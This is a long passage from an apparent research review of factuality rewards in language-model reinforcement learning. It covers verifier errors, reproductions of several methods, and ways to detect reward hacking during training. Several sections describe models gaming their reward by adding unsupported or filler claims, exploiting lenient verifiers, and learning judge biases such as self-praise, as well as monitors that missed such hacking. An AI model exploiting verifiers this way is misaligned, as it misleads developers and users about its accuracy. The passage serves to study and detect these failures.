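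An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows why an average error rate can mislead. The verifier first accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the right one, then on one side only, which halved the range. In both versions, the model ended up giving wrong answers that the verifier nearly always accepted. The one-sided range led to worse results even though it was narrower, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

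However, a leaky verifier doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that had passed an incomplete set of tests during training. Of these rewarded programs, 8.8% were counted as wrong acceptances, but about 48% of those were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The study attributes the extra reward to selection rather than learning.

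Invented biographical details may fall somewhere between these cases. A model can't predict which individual inventions a search will fail to expose, but it could learn which kinds of claims usually pass.

### When the reward model itself hallucinates

Because searching for evidence is slow, some developers train a reward model to predict how factual an answer is. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how such a model handles unfamiliar subjects. They found that fine-tuned models fall back on a blind guess, which depends on the answers given for other unfamiliar subjects in the training data. The model answers "I don't know" if those examples did, and invents details if they gave detailed answers.

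Reward models behave the same way. When every unfamiliar example in the training data was a correct answer, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. It gave unfamiliar answers low scores when every such example was incorrect.

Kang and colleagues argue that reward model scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. If the reward model scores an invented fact as true, reinforcement learning may teach the model being trained to invent more. Scores that are too low mainly lead it to omit some true facts. This argument depends on a false claim being worse than an omission, which is usually the case in a biography.

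Their remedy is a conservative reward model. They generated answers about many subjects with Llama 2 7B and labelled them using FActScore, with 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. They then trained a reward model on these labels, starting from the same Llama 2. Most of Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects are wrong, and those subjects are also unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learns to give low scores to unfamiliar content. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which can include true facts that Llama 2 can't check.

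With accurate scores, this reward has a break-even probability of 0.6. A reward model that scored 60% of false claims as true would lower the break-even probability to zero, so any guess would increase the expected reward.

The team tested both reward models on biographies and on plots of books and films. Only the standard one greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. After reinforcement learning, the two models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with conservative scores stated far fewer false ones at every level of familiarity. It also stated at least as many true facts as the original model, which had no reinforcement learning. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the original model described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

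The method can't correct mistakes in FActScore, which supplied the labels, and the tests cover one small model and two kinds of text. But the finding has consequences for other learned verifiers. Li and colleagues trained KLCF's truthfulness model without the claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle, so it may overrate made-up claims about little-known people.

### Five methods on the same model

Verifier errors also make published gains hard to compare, because each team chooses its own verifier, starting model and test questions. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods: the Meta method; Huang and Chen's FactAlign; KnowRL, which rewards short answers; FLAME, which applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by precision; and FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer and writes that estimate into the prompt.

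The team first tried to repeat each result in its original setting. None of the five reproduced in full:

- FLAME's biographies were more accurate than the published ones, with a FActScore of 54.2 against 47.9. But a judge preferred its answers to those of the standard pipeline only 37.7% of the time, against a published 51.2%, so the claim that accuracy cost no helpfulness didn't hold.
- FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When the team retrained a smaller model without the general conversation data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, it lost 2.6 points.
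- KnowRL's released model raised its reported accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions from 2.0% to 5.7%. Its refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.
- The Meta method raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, about a tenth of the published gains, after about a tenth of the published training.
- FAITH gained 0.33 points, against 1.20 for the matching version in its paper. It almost never refused a question, although it classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown to the model.

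The FactAlign retraining also gives a rare measurement of claim packing. The average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the shorter answers contained about 59 claims instead of 54. The number of unsupported claims grew faster than the number of supported ones.

KnowRL's factual term is a recall reward applied to the model's written reasoning. In Ren and colleagues' original definition, it equals the number of supported facts divided by 15, capped at 1, and counts only when the final answer is wrong. It does not penalize false facts. A wrong answer normally loses one point, but 15 supported facts in the reasoning cancel that loss, even if they are irrelevant to the question.

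To compare the five methods, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. They tested the resulting models on biographies, AlpacaFact prompts, and two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The table shows the biography results. The last two columns count only the supported claims that a language model judged relevant to the question.

| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
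|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Meta method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH's precision after filtering rose, but this is an artefact of extremely short answers. FAITH was trained on brief answers to factual questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The Meta method raised filtered F1@20 by 0.017. KnowRL's precision fell significantly.

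On SimpleQA, the Meta method made the model guess much more often. Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model got 34 right and 154 wrong and declined the rest. The trained model got 52 right and 534 wrong. This change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning wasn't responsible. Across all the methods, the training step after fine-tuning moved long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points, and none of the differences was significant.

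Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that gave long answers, with the largest drops on AlpacaFact. Filler claims appeared in 36% of the Meta method's biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. But the other methods that gave long answers had higher rates, up to about 46%, and the untrained model lost more precision to the filter on biographies than the Meta method did. The experiment therefore shows that the Meta method rewards filler, but not that training with it produced more filler than the model would have written anyway.

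The team also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, although FLAME's answers did not score higher on any of the benchmarks. FactAlign's reward did give FactAlign's answers higher scores. The Meta reward also gave its own model's answers higher scores, but only because all the others failed its format check.

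These results are weak evidence about what the methods can do at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on smaller budgets than the original teams used, and adjusted only small sets of added weights. In the Meta run, the average reward rose from 0.704 to 0.718 over 400 steps, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. A model that has barely improved its reward provides little evidence about the effects of optimising that reward, good or bad. The results are stronger evidence that these methods don't give dependable gains in small training runs.

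### How much the measurements move

In Amatya and colleagues' 300-claim audit, the two annotators checked each claim against web search results and judged its support as well as its relevance. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They also judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items weren't actually claims. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

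Most of the verifier's mistakes in this sample were thus wrong rejections. If the same rates held for all of the untrained model's biographies, the evidence would support about 17 of its 27.6 claims, instead of the 12 that VeriScore counted. This figure is rough, since the sample deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates leave out claims the annotators disagreed on. The number of true claims could be higher still, because the annotators, like VeriScore, had to treat a true claim as unsupported if the search had found nothing about it.

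This evidence suggests that training against VeriScore would give a model more reason to avoid poorly documented facts than to invent things. But the audit covered models whose answers had hardly changed in response to the verifier. Longer training could push wrong acceptances above 3%, because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* also warns that a verifier's error rate can change during training, but only as a hypothesis about verifiers that compare answers with reference material.

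The choice of evidence affected precision more than the choice of method. When the team checked the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. FLAME and the Meta method also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and the Meta method's lead became significant. Both may therefore have shifted the model towards the kinds of facts found in Wikipedia articles. A reward based on Wikipedia, like KLCF's checklist, should produce a stronger shift, since the checklist includes only facts that Wikipedia supports.

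Changing K moved the scores of the same answers by more than 0.1. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. The Meta method's gain of 0.017 was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

Other scoring choices had similar effects. FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out. VeriScore was also inconsistent, extracting identical lists of claims from the same answer less than half the time. The Meta team measured the untrained model's biography precision at 25.9%, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8% for the same model with the same metric. That ten-point gap is almost half the improvement the Meta team reported.

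### The same rewards with different results

In *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), Luo and colleagues ran further tests of the Meta team's VeriScore reward and of Binary RAR, using them as baselines for their own method of marking reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable.

To build the training data, the team had a model reason through and answer 5,000 questions from Reddit. VeriScore then checked the claims in each reasoning step. The team labelled a step reliable if the share of supported claims reached a threshold, and unreliable otherwise. GPT-5 rewrote each answer to remove or soften whatever rested on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The team then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the reasoning,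 the labels and the rewritten answer, so it can consider doubtful facts without stating them in its answer.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks. "Reliability labels" refers to this fine-tuning alone, without the further training under a stronger model.

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall@K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 55.1 | 75.0 | 60.6 |
| | VeriScore reward | 55.5 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
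| | Binary RAR | 54.9 | 73.2 | 59.7 |
| | Reliability labels | 64.1 | 68.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| | VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| | Reliability labels | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| | Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| | Reliability labels | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

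On the two Qwen models, both rewards changed F1@K by less than one point. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised it by more than six points, almost entirely by increasing recall. Precision did not change, so unsupported claims must have increased roughly in proportion to supported ones.

On Factory, the VeriScore reward lowered Llama's precision from 58.9% to 50.1% while raising recall from 59.8% to 84.4%. These averages imply that the number of supported claims rose by about 40% and the number of unsupported ones roughly doubled. Binary RAR had nearly the same effect. F1@K rose from 54.2 to about 61 in both cases, consistent with its formula's leniency towards claims that are unlikely to be true.

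It is strange that Binary RAR raises recall, since it gives no credit for additional claims and each one can only add to the risk of a contradiction. The two rewards differ greatly but changed Llama-3.1-8B in almost the same way, so something they had in common may explain the result better than either formula. Before applying either reward, the team briefly fine-tuned the model to write out its reasoning, which it doesn't do by default. That may have left it with unusually brief answers that any further training would lengthen. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which had the same initial fine-tuning, also gained recall and lost a little precision under both rewards.

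These results conflict less sharply with those of Amatya and colleagues than the averages suggest. Neither re-run found the large rise in precision that the Meta team reported for Llama. The two studies differ in training, preparation and scoring, so comparing them can't establish which of these accounts for the gain in recall.

Reliability labels raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points on the models in the table. Recall fell by about six points on the two Qwen models but rose by eleven on Llama. On Qwen3-14B, answers became 61% shorter, yet recall fell only from 79.9 to 78.8, so most of the deleted text can't have contained supported claims needed for the recall score. Randomly flipping unreliable labels to reliable made answers longer, and flipping reliable labels to unreliable made them shorter.

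The threshold still determines how heavily errors are penalised, as a confidence target does. The best results came from thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5, which penalise an error at most as much as they reward a true step. Luo and colleagues chose this range by its effect on F1@K, which is itself lenient towards doubtful claims. A developer who cared more about errors would choose a higher threshold and accept a lower F1@K.

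VeriScore also supplied the training labels and the test scores. If it wrongly rejects a true but poorly documented fact, the model learns to label that fact unreliable and omit it, and the omission then raises its measured precision. Checking a sample of the deleted claims by hand, or against a different source of evidence, would show how often this happens.

### Error rates and claim counts in system cards

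System cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models, report the models' factual errors. An error rate is easier to interpret alongside the number of claims, because a model can lower its error rate by saying less. One of OpenAI's charts for its GPT-5 models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

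| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones per response, which is a good trade. The trade was less favourable for gpt-5-main, which made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones, so part of its lower error rate came with less information.

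OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that individual claims from GPT-5.5 are 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4, but that its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response. The 23% probably refers to a drop in the error rate, since accuracy that was already above 81% couldn't rise by 23%.

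An example with independent errors shows how both figures can be true. If a model makes ten claims per response and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of its responses contain at least one error. Cutting the error rate by 23%, to 7.7%, while raising the number of claims to about 12.5 lowers that share to 63%, a relative drop of 3%. The reader gets about 2.5 more correct claims and nearly the same number of wrong ones. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much a single error matters, and in a legal or medical answer it can matter a lot.

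OpenAI drew these test conversations from cases where users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that this selection gives any new model a small advantage.

OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, reports error rates on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, user-reported failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

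OpenAI reports these errors as a share of claims and as a share of responses, and both can fall when a model makes fewer claims. On HealthBench, Sol's answers were shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, averaging 1,514 characters instead of 1,922. They also met more of the benchmark's criteria, so the shorter answers didn't reduce coverage on HealthBench, but factual errors were measured on a different set of questions.

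OpenAI corrects its HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. The correction subtracts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Among the five models compared in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest score before the correction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

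## Detecting an imbalance during training

The reward can rise whether the model's answers are becoming more accurate or less accurate. Suppose the reward is F1@64 and the average answer starts with 30 true claims out of 40, for a score of 0.58. Later in training the score reaches 0.64. The average answer could now have 32 true claims out of 36 or 46 out of 80, so the number of false claims could have fallen from 10 to 4 or risen to 34.

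Logging supported and unsupported claims separately distinguishes these cases. It also gives an earlier warning than precision, because a developer can work out how many of the added claims are true. If an answer grows from 30 true claims out of 40 to 36 out of 50, precision falls only from 0.75 to 0.72, but 4 of the 10 added claims are false. If the developer thinks a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, answers get worse when fewer than half of the added claims are true.

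These counts need to be read alongside several other measurements. Tokens per answer and claims per token show whether the model is packing more claims into its answers. The refusal rate is needed because a model that refuses half its prompts and doubles its claims on the rest keeps the same average number of claims. Filler improves every count, so detecting it requires a relevance check or a win rate. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, but not in which direction. Each reward term also needs a separate plot.

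Most of this monitoring takes little extra compute, because a reward based on claims already produces the claim counts. Relevance and win rates need extra calls to a judge, so it makes sense to measure them only every 20 to 50 steps, on a fixed set of a few hundred prompts. A reward that judges the whole answer at once, like Binary RAR's, also needs a separate claim count.

### Four patterns in the logs

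The table shows what to expect from three kinds of failure and from honest improvement, given the incentives and the experiments described so far.

| Measure | Verbose hallucination | Terseness | Filler | Honest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | Rise | Fall | Rise | Steady or rise |
| Unsupported claims | Rise | Fall | Steady or fall | Fall |
| Precision | Drifts down | Rises | Rises | Rises |
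| Tokens per answer | Rise | Fall | Usually rise | Rise or fall |
| Claims per 100 tokens | Steady, or rise with packing | Fall if answers get vaguer | Steady | Steady |
| Refusals | Steady or fall | Often rise | Steady or fall | Rise only where answers used to be wrong |
| Share of relevant claims | Steady | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Win rate | Often rises | Usually falls | Falls | Steady or rises |

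The win rate is a poor way to detect verbose hallucination, since GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the answers from KLCF's checklist-only run despite their extra false claims. It is much better at detecting filler, and it fell well below 50% in the Meta runs without a relevance term.

Terseness and real improvement can look alike at first, because both make answers shorter and more precise. The number of supported claims distinguishes them. In Chen and colleagues' Binary RAR experiment, biographies lost more than half their claims but almost none of their correct ones. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but their win rate, uncorrected for length, barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%.

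### Reading KLCF's training curves

Li and colleagues published a curve for every term in KLCF's reward, so their 14-billion-parameter run is a useful test of how much we can learn from such curves. The last column below shows each term's change multiplied by its weight.

| Term | Weight | Start | End | Added to total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist recall | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.088 |
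| Checklist precision | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| Preference model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.070 |
| Format | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Length penalty | 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |

Learning the required format accounts for about 72% of the rise in total reward, and the three factual terms together account for about 20%. The rise in the total therefore mostly reflects the model learning where to put its tags.

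The separate curves are more informative, but they don't show which pattern the run followed. Responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 while checklist recall nearly doubled, which fits both verbose hallucination and real improvement. Claim counts would distinguish the two, but Li and colleagues don't plot them. The KL curve doesn't help either, because it levelled off at around 0.005, and a reader couldn't infer a sevenfold increase in length from that value.

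The rising truthfulness reward suggests real improvement only to the extent that the truthfulness model is reliable. At the end of training, the truthfulness model rated claims at 0.95 on average, but the trained model's precision, measured against outside evidence, was 0.55 on LongWiki and 0.70 on LongFact.

Part of this gap comes from what each measure counts as an error. The external tests treat a claim as unsupported if the evidence doesn't settle it, whereas the truthfulness model never trained on such claims. The team found that Wikipedia supported 80% of the base model's claims on the training questions, or 95% excluding unresolved claims.

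The questions differ too. More than half of these claims came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, where Wikipedia supported 86% of the claims. It supported 79% of the claims from questions modelled on LongFact and only 60% from those modelled on LongWiki. A truthfulness model's probabilities may also be inaccurate. Li and colleagues trained theirs on a sample with two supported claims for every refuted one, a much lower ratio than in the original data.

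The gap shows that a truthfulness reward of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of claims have outside support. It doesn't show that the model learned to exploit its reward, because a large gap existed before training, when the truthfulness reward was 0.85 and the base model's external precision was 0.44 on LongWiki and 0.69 on LongFact. Even those starting figures aren't strictly comparable, because in the external tests the base model was given ten worked examples and made roughly 57 claims per LongFact answer, far too many to fit into the 100 tokens it wrote at the start of training.

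A better check would be to run the external verifier on the same training questions at several checkpoints. A constant gap would suggest differences in definition, while a widening one would suggest the model was exploiting the truthfulness model's errors.

### The term that varies most drives the update

A term's weight in the reward formula may not reflect how much it affects what a model learns. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt, so a term affects training only through how its score varies within the group. If every answer in a group has the same truthfulness score, truthfulness has no effect on the update, however large its weight.

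Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, put this into a formula. For a large group in which the terms of a reward are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

spread of the weighted term / spread of the total reward

where the spread is the standard deviation within the group. Suppose recall has a weight of 0.25 and a spread of 0.15, and truthfulness has a weight of 0.5 and a spread of 0.02. (These spreads are invented, since Li and colleagues don't publish theirs.) The weighted spreads are 0.0375 for recall and 0.01 for truthfulness, and the total reward has a spread of √(0.0375² + 0.01²), or 0.039. Recall then has a correlation of 0.97 with the advantage, and truthfulness has one of 0.26. Recall accounts for 93% of the variation that drives the update, even though its weight is half as large.

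The result is worse if covering more facts tends to make an answer less truthful. The general formula adds the covariance between the terms:

correlation with the advantage = (variance of the term + its covariance with the other terms) / (spread of the term × spread of the total)

If the correlation between recall and truthfulness is −0.5, the correlation between truthfulness and the advantage becomes −0.26. Training would then tend to favour the less truthful answers in each group, even though truthfulness has twice the weight of recall. In this example, the correlation between truthfulness and the advantage turns negative once the correlation between recall and truthfulness is below about −0.27.

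Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, rewarding both accuracy and readability. The readability reward varied more and came to dominate. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model paraphrased the English instead of translating it, and the readability formula gave the result 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations only 35.6% of the time.

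Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. With this method, the same Llama model scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, with a win rate of 68.8%. Dr. GRPO did worse than this method in every translation test. It drops the division by the group's standard deviation, but that division scales all the reward terms equally, so removing it doesn't change their relative influence.

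*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, takes the same approach and adds a second normalisation across the whole batch. It starts from a different problem, the information lost when rewards are added together before they are normalised. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this in their captioning work. For example, with weights of 0.25 on recall and 0.5 on truthfulness, an answer scoring 0.8 on recall and 0.7 on truthfulness has the same total as one scoring 0.4 and 0.9. GRPO gives both answers the same advantage, although the first has twice the recall and the second is more truthful.

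The NVIDIA experiments also show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, and keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often answers to competition problems exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A factual reward could similarly reward recall only when precision is above some threshold.

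Separate normalisation can amplify verifier noise. If truthfulness scores within a group have a standard deviation of only 0.02, much of that variation may be noise, and dividing by 0.02 scales it up to the size of a real signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's normalisation, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the same holds for a single reward term, a standard deviation of 0.02 produces about 56 times as much noise as one of 0.15, other things being equal.

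The spreads also change during training. In a tool-use experiment in *SAW* (2026), one reward levelled off early while another kept changing. A developer should therefore log each term's spread within groups and its correlation with the advantage throughout the run. Both can be calculated from scores the algorithm has already computed, so logging them takes almost no extra computation.

### A training verifier against three other judges

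All the measurements so far depend on the training verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used other judges to check the verifier's decisions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

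The team's main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Looking only at new credit excludes mistakes that the verifier was already making about the original model.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. HealthBench scores for the medical runs agreed with the panel. They peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and then lost a quarter of their gain, but ended near their peak under the stronger one.

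Most wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size: the answer met only part of the criterion, the verifier inferred something the answer never stated, or the verifier accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A claim verifier could make the same mistakes. For example, it could accept "born in Vienna in 1902" when a page confirms only the city.

These comparisons isolate verifier failure, because the panel and the verifier apply the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, the team had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

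| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Such a rubric is close to a pure checklist reward and creates the same incentive to guess. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

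The claim counts also show why precision alone can miss the problem. When the team followed the same prompts through training, meeting more of the presence criteria correlated with more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). Pooling all the prompts hid even the rise in incorrect claims, because hard questions had both lower rubric scores and more mistakes. Tracking a fixed set of prompts and comparing each one with itself keeps differences in difficulty from hiding that rise.

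However, the panel's instructions probably exaggerated the decline. Judges rated factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer with five or more false claims got the lowest rating regardless of length. They were also told to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable but not neutral. The evidence that the rubrics caused the decline is also only correlational, since the team didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

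### Held-out verifiers

A developer can copy the Scale AI design by keeping one verifier out of training and using it only for checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs such a check every 20 steps, with a stronger judge from a different model family and prompts unlike those used in training. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between that score and the training judge's, and the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the full training reward, because a method that only slowed learning would seem to reduce reward hacking.

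The main cost is judge calls. Three judges grading 300 answers make 900 calls per checkpoint, and checking claims against web searches would cost more. The comparison also misses any error the verifiers share. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human expert grades about as well as the three panel members did, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini's agreement score was only about four to six points lower, yet training against it produced far more exploitation. A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can exploit it.

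For factual claims, the held-out verifier should also use different evidence from the one used in training, because a second model using the same Wikipedia pages would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second verifier. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The measure improves as this difference shrinks, which happens as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising to the end. But the measure can't reveal gaps in the rubric. Under the stronger verifier, it kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

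Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested detection on runs with a known flaw, a bias they had deliberately given the judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. They dated the start of hacking to the point where both the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the rewarded habit had become common among high-scoring answers. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

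Models learned to exploit a bias in the reward sooner when the behavior it favored already tended to accompany good answers. If this holds for factual rewards, a verifier's tendency to over-reward plausible detail would be among the first biases a model learns to exploit, because good answers also contain detail.

The team then gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, and narrowed down when the shortcut began. It found hacking in all six runs, and its best version was off from the estimated starting step by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Gradual changes in style are hard to see in a single answer, which is also a reason to save answers from the start of a run.

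### Stopping rules, weight sweeps and audits

In the Binary RAR experiments, Chen and colleagues stopped training if the model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten general ability tests, which covered conversation, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code. The rule is simple and guards against broad damage, but it requires running all ten tests at every checkpoint and acts only after the damage has happened. The published version of their VeriScore-trained model had already fallen by well over 10% on AlpacaEval.

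Noise is a problem when scores are low. Qwen3-4B started at 12.6 on ArenaHard, so a relative drop of 10% is only 1.3 points. On a test with 500 prompts, chance can easily produce a change of that size, and running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely.

A stopping rule can also miss real failures. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise, one model's instruction-following score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. They suspect the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the same habits as the biased judge. Such a rule could miss verbose hallucination in the same way, since judges often reward length. A stopping rule for factuality should therefore include a limit on unsupported claims per answer, measured by the held-out verifier.

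Short weight sweeps can find a better balance before the main run. At KLCF's speed of 212 seconds per step, trying six sets of weights for 100 steps each would take about 35 hours on 16 H100 processors. With FActScore as the reward, it would take about 190 hours. A sweep of this length can reveal early changes in length or refusals, but it would have caught only two of the six cases of hacking that Wang and colleagues dated. Weights can also appear not to matter if the values tested are too close together, as NVIDIA's were between 1 and 0.5. A short sweep would be more informative if the chosen weights changed each term's share of the spread within groups.

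Human audits are the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on another model's judgment, and small ones are affordable. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, checking 25 biographies at each of two checkpoints would cost $200. But small samples detect only large changes. If about 80% of claims are true, checking 100 claims from each checkpoint can reliably detect a change in precision of about 11 percentage points, and checking 300 can detect a change of about 6. In practice, the smallest detectable changes are somewhat larger, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

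Estimating precision requires a random sample of claims, but a targeted sample finds faults faster. The most useful claims to check are those that the training verifier has started to accept and the held-out verifier rejects, especially in the answers with the highest rewards. Annotators who see only the claims in the new answer can't identify facts that the model has stopped including. They could do so if they were also given the original model's answer to the same question and asked which correct and useful facts have disappeared.
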